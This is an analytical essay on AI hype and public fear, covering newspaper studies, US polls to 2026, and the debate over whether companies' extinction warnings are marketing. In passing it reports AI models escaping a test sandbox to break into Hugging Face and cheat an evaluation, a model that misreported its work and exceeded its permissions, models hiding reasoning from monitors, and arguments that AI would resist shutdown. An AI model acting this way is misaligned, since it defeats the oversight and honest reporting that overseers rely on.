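Concerns about AI in the 1980s were as varied as the hopes for it. In their search of newspaper abstracts, Fast and Horvitz found that the early 1980s brought the first article to raise the fear that AI would put people out of work and the first report of a robot killing a factory worker. Nuclear war was another concern. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of American researchers, opposed the military's plans for AI because they expected the systems to be unreliable in the confusion of battle. Here the hype raised concern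 in a way that critics of hype would approve of, because researchers who knew the technology's limits were warning about the danger of the generals' belief in it.

### Superintelligence out of season

After the second AI winter, many researchers dropped the AI label, but a small group of writers laid out most of the arguments about superintelligence that people still use. Concern about catastrophe therefore did not simply follow hype. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted in 1993 that machines of greater than human intelligence would end the human era. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips and nothing in that goal requires it to stop. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources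 and resist being switched off, because both help them reach the goal.

There was no boom in AI products for these writers to profit from, but many of their hopes for the technology were high. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) combined forecasts of machine intelligence with hopes of overcoming death, and several people who wrote about the danger also hoped for a glorious future if machine intelligence turned out well. Their arguments grew out of a kind of deep hype, which circulated among futurists while ordinary AI research was out of fashion.

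The press at first took little notice of existential risk from AI. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched newspapers for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The first in the British press, in 2007, publicised a television series in which the physicist Michio Kaku promised mastery over matter and life, with Kurzweil and Bostrom among the guests. The next landmark was the 2012 opening of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. The number of articles in English-language news climbed from about 2017, and her search found more than 2,000 in all. Such a search partly measures the spread of the phrase, because "existential risk" was a young term in the 2000s and the search would miss an article about killer robots that did not use it.

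The 2000s show that people can develop arguments about AI's dangers without help from marketing, but also suggest that few people will read those arguments without excitement about the technology. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos offers an explanation for both in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which describes hype as moving from one social group to another instead of fading. It moves either because engineers rename their work or because people outside the field take up its old ambitions. On this account, the engineers of the 2000s kept the methods and left the promises to philosophers and futurists.

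Galanos also objects to the metaphor of an AI winter. AI is a bundle of techniques, and many of them kept improving after funders lost faith, or there would have been no revival. The word "winter" also suggests that another one is inevitable. He interviewed 25 British AI specialists, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They believed that fears rose along with promises, and told him that hype can harm their work by leading people to expect or fear more than they can deliver. Many still admitted to exaggerating a little to win grants.

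### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The main study by Fast and Horvitz measures part of this history. They collected the full text of the more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which numbered over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns it expressed, if any, from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control.

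The newspaper's coverage of AI fell as the second AI winter set in, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Both kinds became more common after 2009, so readers saw more alarm during the boom than during the slump, but also more enthusiasm.

The figures for particular worries are more revealing because the researchers calculated them as a percentage of each year's articles about AI. If fear had only followed the volume of publicity, those percentages would have stayed level as the number of articles grew. The worry that AI was not making enough progress peaked in 1988, as the first boom in the data ended and the winter began, and then declined. In the second boom, a growing share of articles expressed concern that AI might work too well. The share that mentioned loss of control more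 than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and fear for jobs also rose sharply in the later years.

The workers agreed well on which paragraphs were about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic. Loss of control came up just 231 times in thirty years, about eight times a year, so a few articles could change the trend. To avoid missing any concerns, the researchers counted one as present if a single worker marked it. When they checked paragraphs flagged under this rule for military uses, about one in five did not express the concern. Such errors add noise, but they would produce a rising trend only if they had become more common over time.

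To test one of the trends elsewhere, the researchers trained a simple program on the newspaper paragraphs to recognise fears of losing control. They then applied it to every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share expressing these fears followed a similar path, though Reddit users may have been repeating what they read in the papers.

Fast and Horvitz note that the rise in 2009 came after a revival of neural networks, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models, and after a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California where computer scientists had discussed whether AI research needed limits. They do not claim to know what caused the rise. Horvitz had helped lead the panel behind the meeting. The story was itself a warning, so concern about AI may have been a cause of the new coverage as well as a result of it.

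### Famous outsiders, 2014 to 2018

Concern about losing control of AI reached a much larger audience in 2014. In May, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. Nerlich notes that the Hollywood film *Transcendence* prompted the article. Elon Musk, then best known for electric cars and rockets, called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and from 2015 he appeared increasingly often in British coverage of the subject.

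Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, uses the term "expanding experts" for people who carry their authority from one field into another. He arranged their press statements from 2014 to 2018 in chronological order and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that AI specialists were largely absent from these debates and recommended that governments bring them in. On his evidence, fear of AI spread because the people expressing it were famous, rather than because of a sales campaign.

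Specialists were involved too. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, was one of Hawking's three co-authors, though journalists gave Hawking the headline, and the Asilomar meeting of 2009 had consisted of people in the field. Hawking and Musk may have alarmed people about a danger they had not studied closely, but the danger may still be real. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Specialists were prominent among the signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to develop neural networks and had just left Google.

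### What the polls have measured since 2021

The polling organisation Pew has asked Americans about AI every year since 2021, which makes its series the best available record of public feeling through the current boom. The question is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives these results:

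| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the change happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The later movements are small enough to be due to chance. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the 2021 question was also worded slightly differently. It used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", with an explanation that these learn tasks such as recognising speech. The earlier experiments on labels give some reason to wonder whether "computer programs" calmed people, but the change in wording cannot explain the jump in 2023.

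Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Adults under 30 were less worried at first, but the share who are worried has kept rising, to 55% in June 2026. Jobs are a large part of the concern. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

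Pew's respondents also say only which feeling is stronger, so someone who goes from uneasy to terrified gives the same answer both times. Answers to questions about the strength of concern, or about harm, have changed more in recent years. In December 2025 Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years, although GPT-5 had disappointed many people that August. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported a Quinnipiac University poll from March in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. Semafor reported that in a series from Gallup and Bentley University, attitudes had improved for two years before the share who see more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in 2026. Over the same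 boom, then, concern stayed level in Pew's surveys, rose in Fox's and Quinnipiac's, and fell then rose in Gallup's.

Surveys agree more about where opinion stands now. Roser compared five American surveys, leaving out polls of people who had volunteered to join a panel, because such panels can badly distort results. All five found more people negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the wording. Pew, which offered a middle answer, found that only 9% of people were more excited than concerned, while Quinnipiac, which did not, found that 34% expected more good than harm.

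Extreme risks worry many people too. In September 2026, after a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This doesn't mean they expect it to happen, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider unlikely. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

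Polls that can be compared before and after the September warnings suggest that the warnings did little to raise concern. Quinnipiac found that 53% saw more harm than good in AI, statistically the same as in March. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share who held that view at 63%. In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Those two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Pew let people answer that they were not sure and 16% did, but there is no sign of a surge. Quinnipiac's question about survival might have shown one, but its March release had no matching figure.

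### In the trough and at the peak

While the public worried, Gartner said the hype was over. In January, Gartner (2026) said that AI would be in the trough of disillusionment throughout the year. In May, it assessed 30 technologies for its chart of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and found none on the plateau of productivity, according to Hwang. *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026) reported that by September Gartner's analysts had placed generative AI "firmly" in the trough.

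Over the same months, Gartner kept raising its estimate of what the world would spend on AI in 2026. In January it forecast $2.52 trillion, 44% more than in 2025. It raised that to $2.59 trillion in May and $2.7 trillion in September, an increase of 49.5% on the year before. Some of the September revision may be due to Gartner adding AI agents and assistants for consumers to the forecast. But it also raised its forecast for growth in spending on generative AI models from 110% to 117%, and spending on a technology doesn't usually double when its buyers are disillusioned.

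A week after the September forecast, Gartner's Japanese branch published its own chart of cloud computing and AI. ITmedia reported that the chart put "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at the peak of inflated expectations, along with AI agents and robots. Those models are mostly generative AI, so the same products were at the peak as "frontier AI" and in the trough as "generative AI".

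Gartner can defend both placements. The trough reflects the disappointment of companies that tried ambitious projects of their own and now prefer simple AI features in software they already use. The largest share of the spending goes on data centres and other infrastructure for work that technology companies expect to come. The Japanese chart covers a different market, and agents are newer than chatbots. Even so, testing whether concern falls when hype does requires deciding whose expectations to count. In 2026, corporate software buyers were disappointed but investors in data centres were not. The polls record the fears of the general public, whose expectations Gartner's charts do not measure.

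### Why the causes are hard to separate

Concern rose by 14 points between Pew's December 2022 survey, taken two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and its next one the following summer. In between, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, OpenAI released a much stronger model, companies advertised AI in all kinds of products, more than a thousand public figures called for a six-month pause in training the largest systems, and Hinton gave his warning. The hype, the abilities of the new models and the warnings could each explain the rise, but a single jump cannot show which was responsible, because all three arrived within about eight months.

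More years of data would not help researchers tell the three influences apart if all three kept rising together. The influences also affect one another. A capable model attracts publicity, which brings in money to build a more capable one. Both the model and the publicity give scientists a reason to speak out and newspapers a reason to quote them. Warnings can also add to the excitement, as the coverage after Asilomar may have done. Researchers therefore need times or places where the influences diverge, and there have been only a few.

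The AI winters are the clearest cases, because expectations fell while the technology stood still or slowly improved. In both winters, people talked less in public about machines taking over, which supports the idea that hype draws attention to such fears. But people unaffected by the funding cuts kept making the arguments, and in the 2000s made them more precise. Weizenbaum feared that people would trust programs too much, and the programs' weakness even gave him more reason to. Low public concern in those years is little evidence about whether the arguments were sound, because most people had not heard them.

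Since 2023, models have gone from answering questions to carrying out long pieces of work as agents, and spending has multiplied, yet the balance of concern and excitement in Pew's surveys has barely changed. If concern closely followed either ability or investment, it should have kept rising. Perhaps most people made up their minds when they first met the technology, but that can't fully explain the increases that Quinnipiac and Fox found. Those increases came mostly before 2026, which Gartner describes as a year of disillusionment. Public concern didn't fall much that year either. Quinnipiac's figure for more harm than good barely moved between March and September.

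Fox found that worry about AI was growing even as regular use of it grew. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup finding that wealthy nations with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This does not prove that using AI makes anyone afraid, because wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, including how much people there have to lose.

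Comparisons within one country avoid some of that difficulty. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that possibility in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers, the method that Roser avoided, but Pew's and AP-NORC's surveys also find Democrats more worried than Republicans. Both groups lived through the same product launches and could use the same models, so neither hype nor capability can easily explain why a gap opened between them, unless they heard different things about AI or trusted different people on the subject. Politics is a more likely cause. By late 2026, a Republican president was resisting calls to slow AI down, and 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of it.

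## Are warnings of catastrophe a form of advertising?

The warnings of September 2026 barely changed poll results, but they revived an old accusation that AI companies talk about the end of the world because it makes their products sound powerful. If that is true, anyone who discounts the industry's promises should discount its warnings too.

### Lee Vinsel's complaint

People who say that warnings of catastrophe are advertising often use Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", but he coined it to describe critics of technology rather than the companies that sell it. His essay "You're Doing It Wrong" (2021) is about academics, journalists and film-makers who accept boosters' claims that an invention will soon transform society, and dispute only whether the change will be good. They therefore repeat a start-up's publicity with dangers in place of benefits.

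Vinsel took some of his main examples from social media. Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the documentary *The Social Dilemma* describe companies that can steer people's behaviour with targeted advertising. Vinsel objected that the companies make the same boast to their advertisers, and that the evidence for it falls well short of the claim. He also thought that critics had something to gain, because grants for studying the ethics of a technology are easier to win if the technology is expected to change everything.

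He advised finding out what a technology can do before worrying about it. But a warning made without evidence can still turn out to be true. Someone who warned in 2021, without evidence, that AI agents would soon break into companies' computers would have been spreading criti-hype, but agents had done so by 2026.

Some critics also accuse AI companies of issuing warnings for commercial gain. Vice, introducing a podcast episode with Vinsel, suggested that people who say AI could ruin us are selling something. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* applied this to particular firms. It quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who expected that by the end of 2028 an AI system would probably be able to build a better version of itself unaided. It also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money at historic levels. Raising money while issuing warnings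 doesn't show that the warnings are meant to attract investors, so the charge needs better evidence.

### What happened in September 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that month asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

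On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his posts. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. He said executives tone down their language for the press and are more frightened in private.

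Evan Hubinger, who leads a team of safety researchers at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low. Coxon likewise told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

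Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay within hours.

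On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected calls for AI companies to slow development together. He argued that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to train its models safely (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent to make it more secure, without asking other companies to do the same.

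Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, went further in an interview with CBS News, saying that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that frightening people was irresponsible (Financial Express, *'Scaring people is unnecessary'*). He also questioned the motives of those giving the warnings, and Hong (2026) took the headline *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* from his remarks.

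### Two readings of the same posts

Coxon denied that he was taking part in a marketing stunt. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio argued that companies valued so highly need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. He accepted that the risks might be real, but counted Coxon's and Amodei's fears as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

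Those last three words make his claim easy to defend but hard to test, because if a public resignation counts as part of the pitch whatever the person resigning intended, so does any warning. A doctor who says a drug is dangerously strong may also make it sound effective, but we would call her an advertiser only if she said it to sell the drug. Serazio makes a good case that warnings can help a company. But the usual accusation is that companies issue warnings for that purpose, and his only support for this is that they need money.

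The journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued in his newsletter, Big Technology, that the warnings were the opposite of good marketing. Americans already disliked AI, politicians had used the researchers' statements to call for hearings and pauses, and both companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. If this was marketing, he wrote, it was "a massive failure". These points show that the warnings hurt the companies, but someone may still have hoped to benefit from them, since companies sometimes run campaigns that fail.

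Kantrowitz is more persuasive in his view that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear for humanity but that their percentages are guesswork. Hubinger presented his figure as a personal view, without a calculation. A warning can therefore be sincere, unconnected to sales and still stronger than the evidence allows, which would make it hype but not advertising. Huang's figure of zero is open to the same objection, that it goes beyond the evidence.

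### Why danger might sell

The most familiar explanation of how warnings could work as advertising is that danger implies power. In Serazio's summary, a machine that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. This inference makes sense for some abilities, such as hacking. A model that can break into a bank's computers can also help the bank find its security flaws, which is why critics could describe Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, as "fear-based marketing". The inference is much weaker for loss of control, because a model that ignores its instructions is a worse assistant, however clever it is.

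There is little direct evidence of how buyers respond to such warnings. In their experiment, Hou and colleagues found that people who read articles about catastrophe came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, but they did not ask whether those people would be more likely to pay for AI. Governments may respond differently from consumers, because they do not want a rival to be the first to have a dangerous technology. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has called AI an existential risk and also urged the United States to race China to AGI.

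Admitting a fault may also make a seller more believable. In 2006 Martin Eisend, a marketing researcher, pooled the results of many experiments on such advertising and found that it raises the advertiser's credibility. But these advertisers usually admit something minor, such as a high price or a limited choice of colours. A warning that a product might kill its customers is far more serious than the faults covered in those studies.

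Warnings of extinction may make investors more willing to buy shares in AI companies. Suppose an investor thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 20% chance of making a company enormously valuable and a 70% chance of disappointing. If everyone dies, she loses her money whether or not she bought the shares, so that risk gives her no reason not to buy them. If talk of extinction persuades her that the technology is momentous, she may raise her 20% estimate. Altman seemed to connect the danger with commercial success in 2015, when he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime.

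A pause in development is different, because the investor would survive it and lose money. Warnings of catastrophe should therefore work best as advertising to her when the danger is remote and nobody proposes doing anything about it. By this measure, Amodei's and Coxon's warnings were poor advertising. Amodei described a danger six to twelve months away and wanted companies to improve their products more slowly. Coxon thought that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

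Another theory is that large companies warn of catastrophe to obtain rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in a 2023 essay, using the economist Bruce Yandle's example of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they were good for business. Warnings about AI can likewise be sincere even if some companies profit from the resulting rules. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he also had a stake in the argument.

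Finally, talk of a future catastrophe might spare companies some of the blame for harm their products do now. For that to happen, hearing about the catastrophe would have to make people worry less about the present harm, which experiments can test.

### Launches, funding rounds and resignations

If companies used warnings to promote themselves, we would expect the warnings to come when they had something to promote. At first sight, the timing fits. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI with a public complaint in the same week of May 2024 that the company launched GPT-4o. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, and a few days later the company announced that it had raised $30 billion. Coxon and Amodei spoke while Anthropic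 was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, also mentions this coincidence.

AI companies launch products and raise money so often that a warning is likely to fall near one of these events by chance. Suppose a company makes one big announcement every six weeks, and a warning counts as suspicious if it comes within two weeks either side of one. The suspicious period covers four weeks in every six, so two-thirds of warnings would fall inside it by chance. With two such companies on independent schedules, about 89% would fall near an announcement by at least one of them. The timing of warnings would therefore suggest advertising only if they fell near announcements more often than chance predicts.

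It also matters who chose the timing of a warning. Leike, Sharma and Coxon were leaving their jobs, and their complaints were about their employers. The 2023 letter is a better example for the sceptics, because Musk signed it in the same month that he registered xAI, which later competed with the companies he was asking to pause.

The response to these warnings also varied much more than the warnings did. Lichtenberg reports about 1 million views for Sharma's post and 6.1 million for Leike's, against more than 100 million for Coxon's. He attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres, which had grown during 2026, and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen with both true and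 false claims, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

In a review of AI executives' statements, published in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that they had warned less as their companies had more to sell. If the warnings were advertising, we would expect the opposite. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023 he said he did not think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 blog post on AI's future did not mention extinction. Amodei had also turned to writing about how well things could go.

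Lovely attributes this to the pressures on a growing company. The founders feared the technology before they had anything to sell, but later had to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators who preferred optimism. One reader replied that Altman's record is also consistent with his having used fear to attract money and support to OpenAI, then dropped it once he no longer needed it. Lovely thought this was possible, but guessed that Altman believed what he said in 2015.

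That pattern had ended by September 2026, when both men were calling for a slower pace and had far more to sell than in 2024. Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, while a sceptic could attribute it to the coming share sale. Because these came at the same time, we cannot tell from the dates which explanation is right.

### Speakers with nothing to sell

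A better way to separate the explanations is to look for people who give the same warning without the same interest. Coxon is a partial example. He told Axios that Anthropic's employees own none of their promised stock until they have stayed six months, and that he left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He therefore had no Anthropic shares to gain value from a frightening post. Kantrowitz observes that speaking out has other rewards, including podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at groups that campaign against AI. But those rewards go to the person who leaves and give him no reason to make Anthropic look good.

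The arguments are older than the companies, as the papers by Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good show. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because researchers had raised these concerns for decades, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He added that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Both points seem reasonable, since companies could still exploit arguments they did not invent.

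Private statements are also useful evidence, since an advertisement has to reach the public. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that people there usually had "quite a genuine concern" about extinction. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that more senior employees were generally more worried. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who has often written against AI hype, quoted Marks's remark and took it at face value. He was appalled that a company would build something it considered so dangerous.

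On 24 November Axios published the fullest account so far of what employees say when they are not speaking for their companies. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI, many of whom doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they worried mainly that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or offer explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, and others wanted training to stop.

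IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that testers sometimes could not control the systems. The sources were anonymous, so they gained no fame by speaking, and they also said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, which a company would hardly want in its publicity. However, the article also reported that the companies had much stronger models than the public had seen, including one that had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. A sceptic could fairly call that free advertising. Employees who share an office culture may also influence one another, so two dozen of them should not be counted as two dozen independent witnesses. Their accounts are good evidence that they are afraid, but weaker evidence that their fear is justified.

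### What recruits, customers and investors did

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that many of the people Anthropic hired joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asked them to tell this to the companies they had turned down, and those companies then took more interest in the practice. He says this sometimes happens with customers too. If he is right, a reputation for safety has commercial value, above all in hiring, where a few hundred researchers can make a large difference.

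But those recruits came because of the company's conduct, not because of a frightening description of its product. Zuckerberg also treated safety as a selling point when he wrote that "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." A company can say both that AI is dangerous and that the company itself is the careful supplier, but Zuckerberg's post suggests that a company can also advertise its carefulness while rejecting most of the alarm.

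Kantrowitz had expected the September warnings to weaken interest in the companies' share sales, but Anthropic still sold shares that autumn. We can't tell whether the warnings helped the sale, hurt it or made no difference, because nobody can observe what price the shares would have fetched without them. On the day of the Axios report, the shares fell below their original price for the first time, in premarket trading. The bad news about safety may have caused the fall, but so could many other things.

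Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. The industry was already unpopular with voters. Lichtenberg cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Those protests were mostly about electricity, land and noise, but companies that needed permission to build had little to gain from giving their opponents another argument.

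### Rules and delays

Sceptics reasonably ask whether the companies will act on their warnings when doing so hurts their business. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

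Giving up a new product on the eve of that conference is hard to explain as promotion. But the decision is weaker evidence of fear about extinction than it may seem. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a defective product, and even a company with no interest in superintelligence would hesitate to sell it. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode shows that poor results on safety tests can stop a launch, which critics who call the tests theatre would not expect.

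OpenAI had also paused training on an earlier model for just over two weeks, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen its security. By November, Anthropic had begun working with the outside evaluators Amodei had promised. He says the company has often given up revenue for its mission, though outsiders cannot easily check what it would otherwise have earned. But earlier in 2026, Anthropic retreated from one of its core safety commitments, which suggests it is no longer willing to make every sacrifice it once accepted.

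Voluntary measures are easier to reverse than laws, and AI companies have a weaker record of supporting laws. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which The Obsolete Newsletter describes as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. The governor vetoed it. When the state considered a milder law in 2025, OpenAI asked it to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to certain federal or European arrangements.

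OpenAI's opposition to a law that applied mainly to large developers is hard to reconcile with the theory that it wanted regulation to shut out competitors. It is also hard to reconcile with great alarm about AI. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level, which is a respectable view, but a company that expected catastrophe might have accepted a state law. Anthropic acted more consistently with its own warnings. It concluded that the amended version of SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm, and it endorsed the 2025 law.

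In June 2026 Anthropic proposed further duties in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Developers of the most advanced models would publish regular reports on the risks and have at least one independent evaluator review them. The Decoder reports that the company wanted a report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days. These duties would apply only to developers whose models are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, so a small start-up would be exempt. A growing company that reached this threshold would have to pay for work that Anthropic already does.

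How much a proposal would hurt a company's rivals therefore matters as much as how much it would hurt the company itself. In November Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits would slow Anthropic down, but if they also slow everyone behind it, Anthropic keeps its lead. Amodei had acknowledged this in September, when he wrote that coordination would give more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant it as an answer to companies that fear falling behind, but a suspicious reader could take it as a motive.

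Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies that agree to produce less can charge more. A pact to improve models more slowly might look like such an agreement, so Amodei asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Huang claimed that the companies were asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". His objection is partly persuasive against a pact between companies, but it does not apply to the embedded evaluators, because Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its rivals or for an exemption.

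### The profit in reassurance

Huang has a financial interest of his own, because an industry that trained models more slowly might well buy fewer of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* Huang said that Nvidia would lose value if companies deployed AI unsafely. That is true of a disaster that customers can trace to AI, but Nvidia has less reason to worry about a danger that has not yet done visible damage.

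Most leaders of the largest technology companies have long held views closer to Huang's than to Amodei's. When Lovely surveyed them in 2024, Musk was the only one then running such a company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had said that fear of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon. If warnings of extinction reliably sold AI, these executives were missing an easy way to sell it. The comparison is imperfect because their companies also sell advertising, phones or cloud computing, and have less need than a young AI company to persuade investors that one technology will change everything.

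Lovely draws on *Genius Makers*, a history of AI by the journalist Cade Metz, which describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did this because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving so quickly into AI. Zuckerberg may also have thought that Musk was wrong, as his later statements suggest, but worry about lawmakers is a business reason for wanting less alarm.

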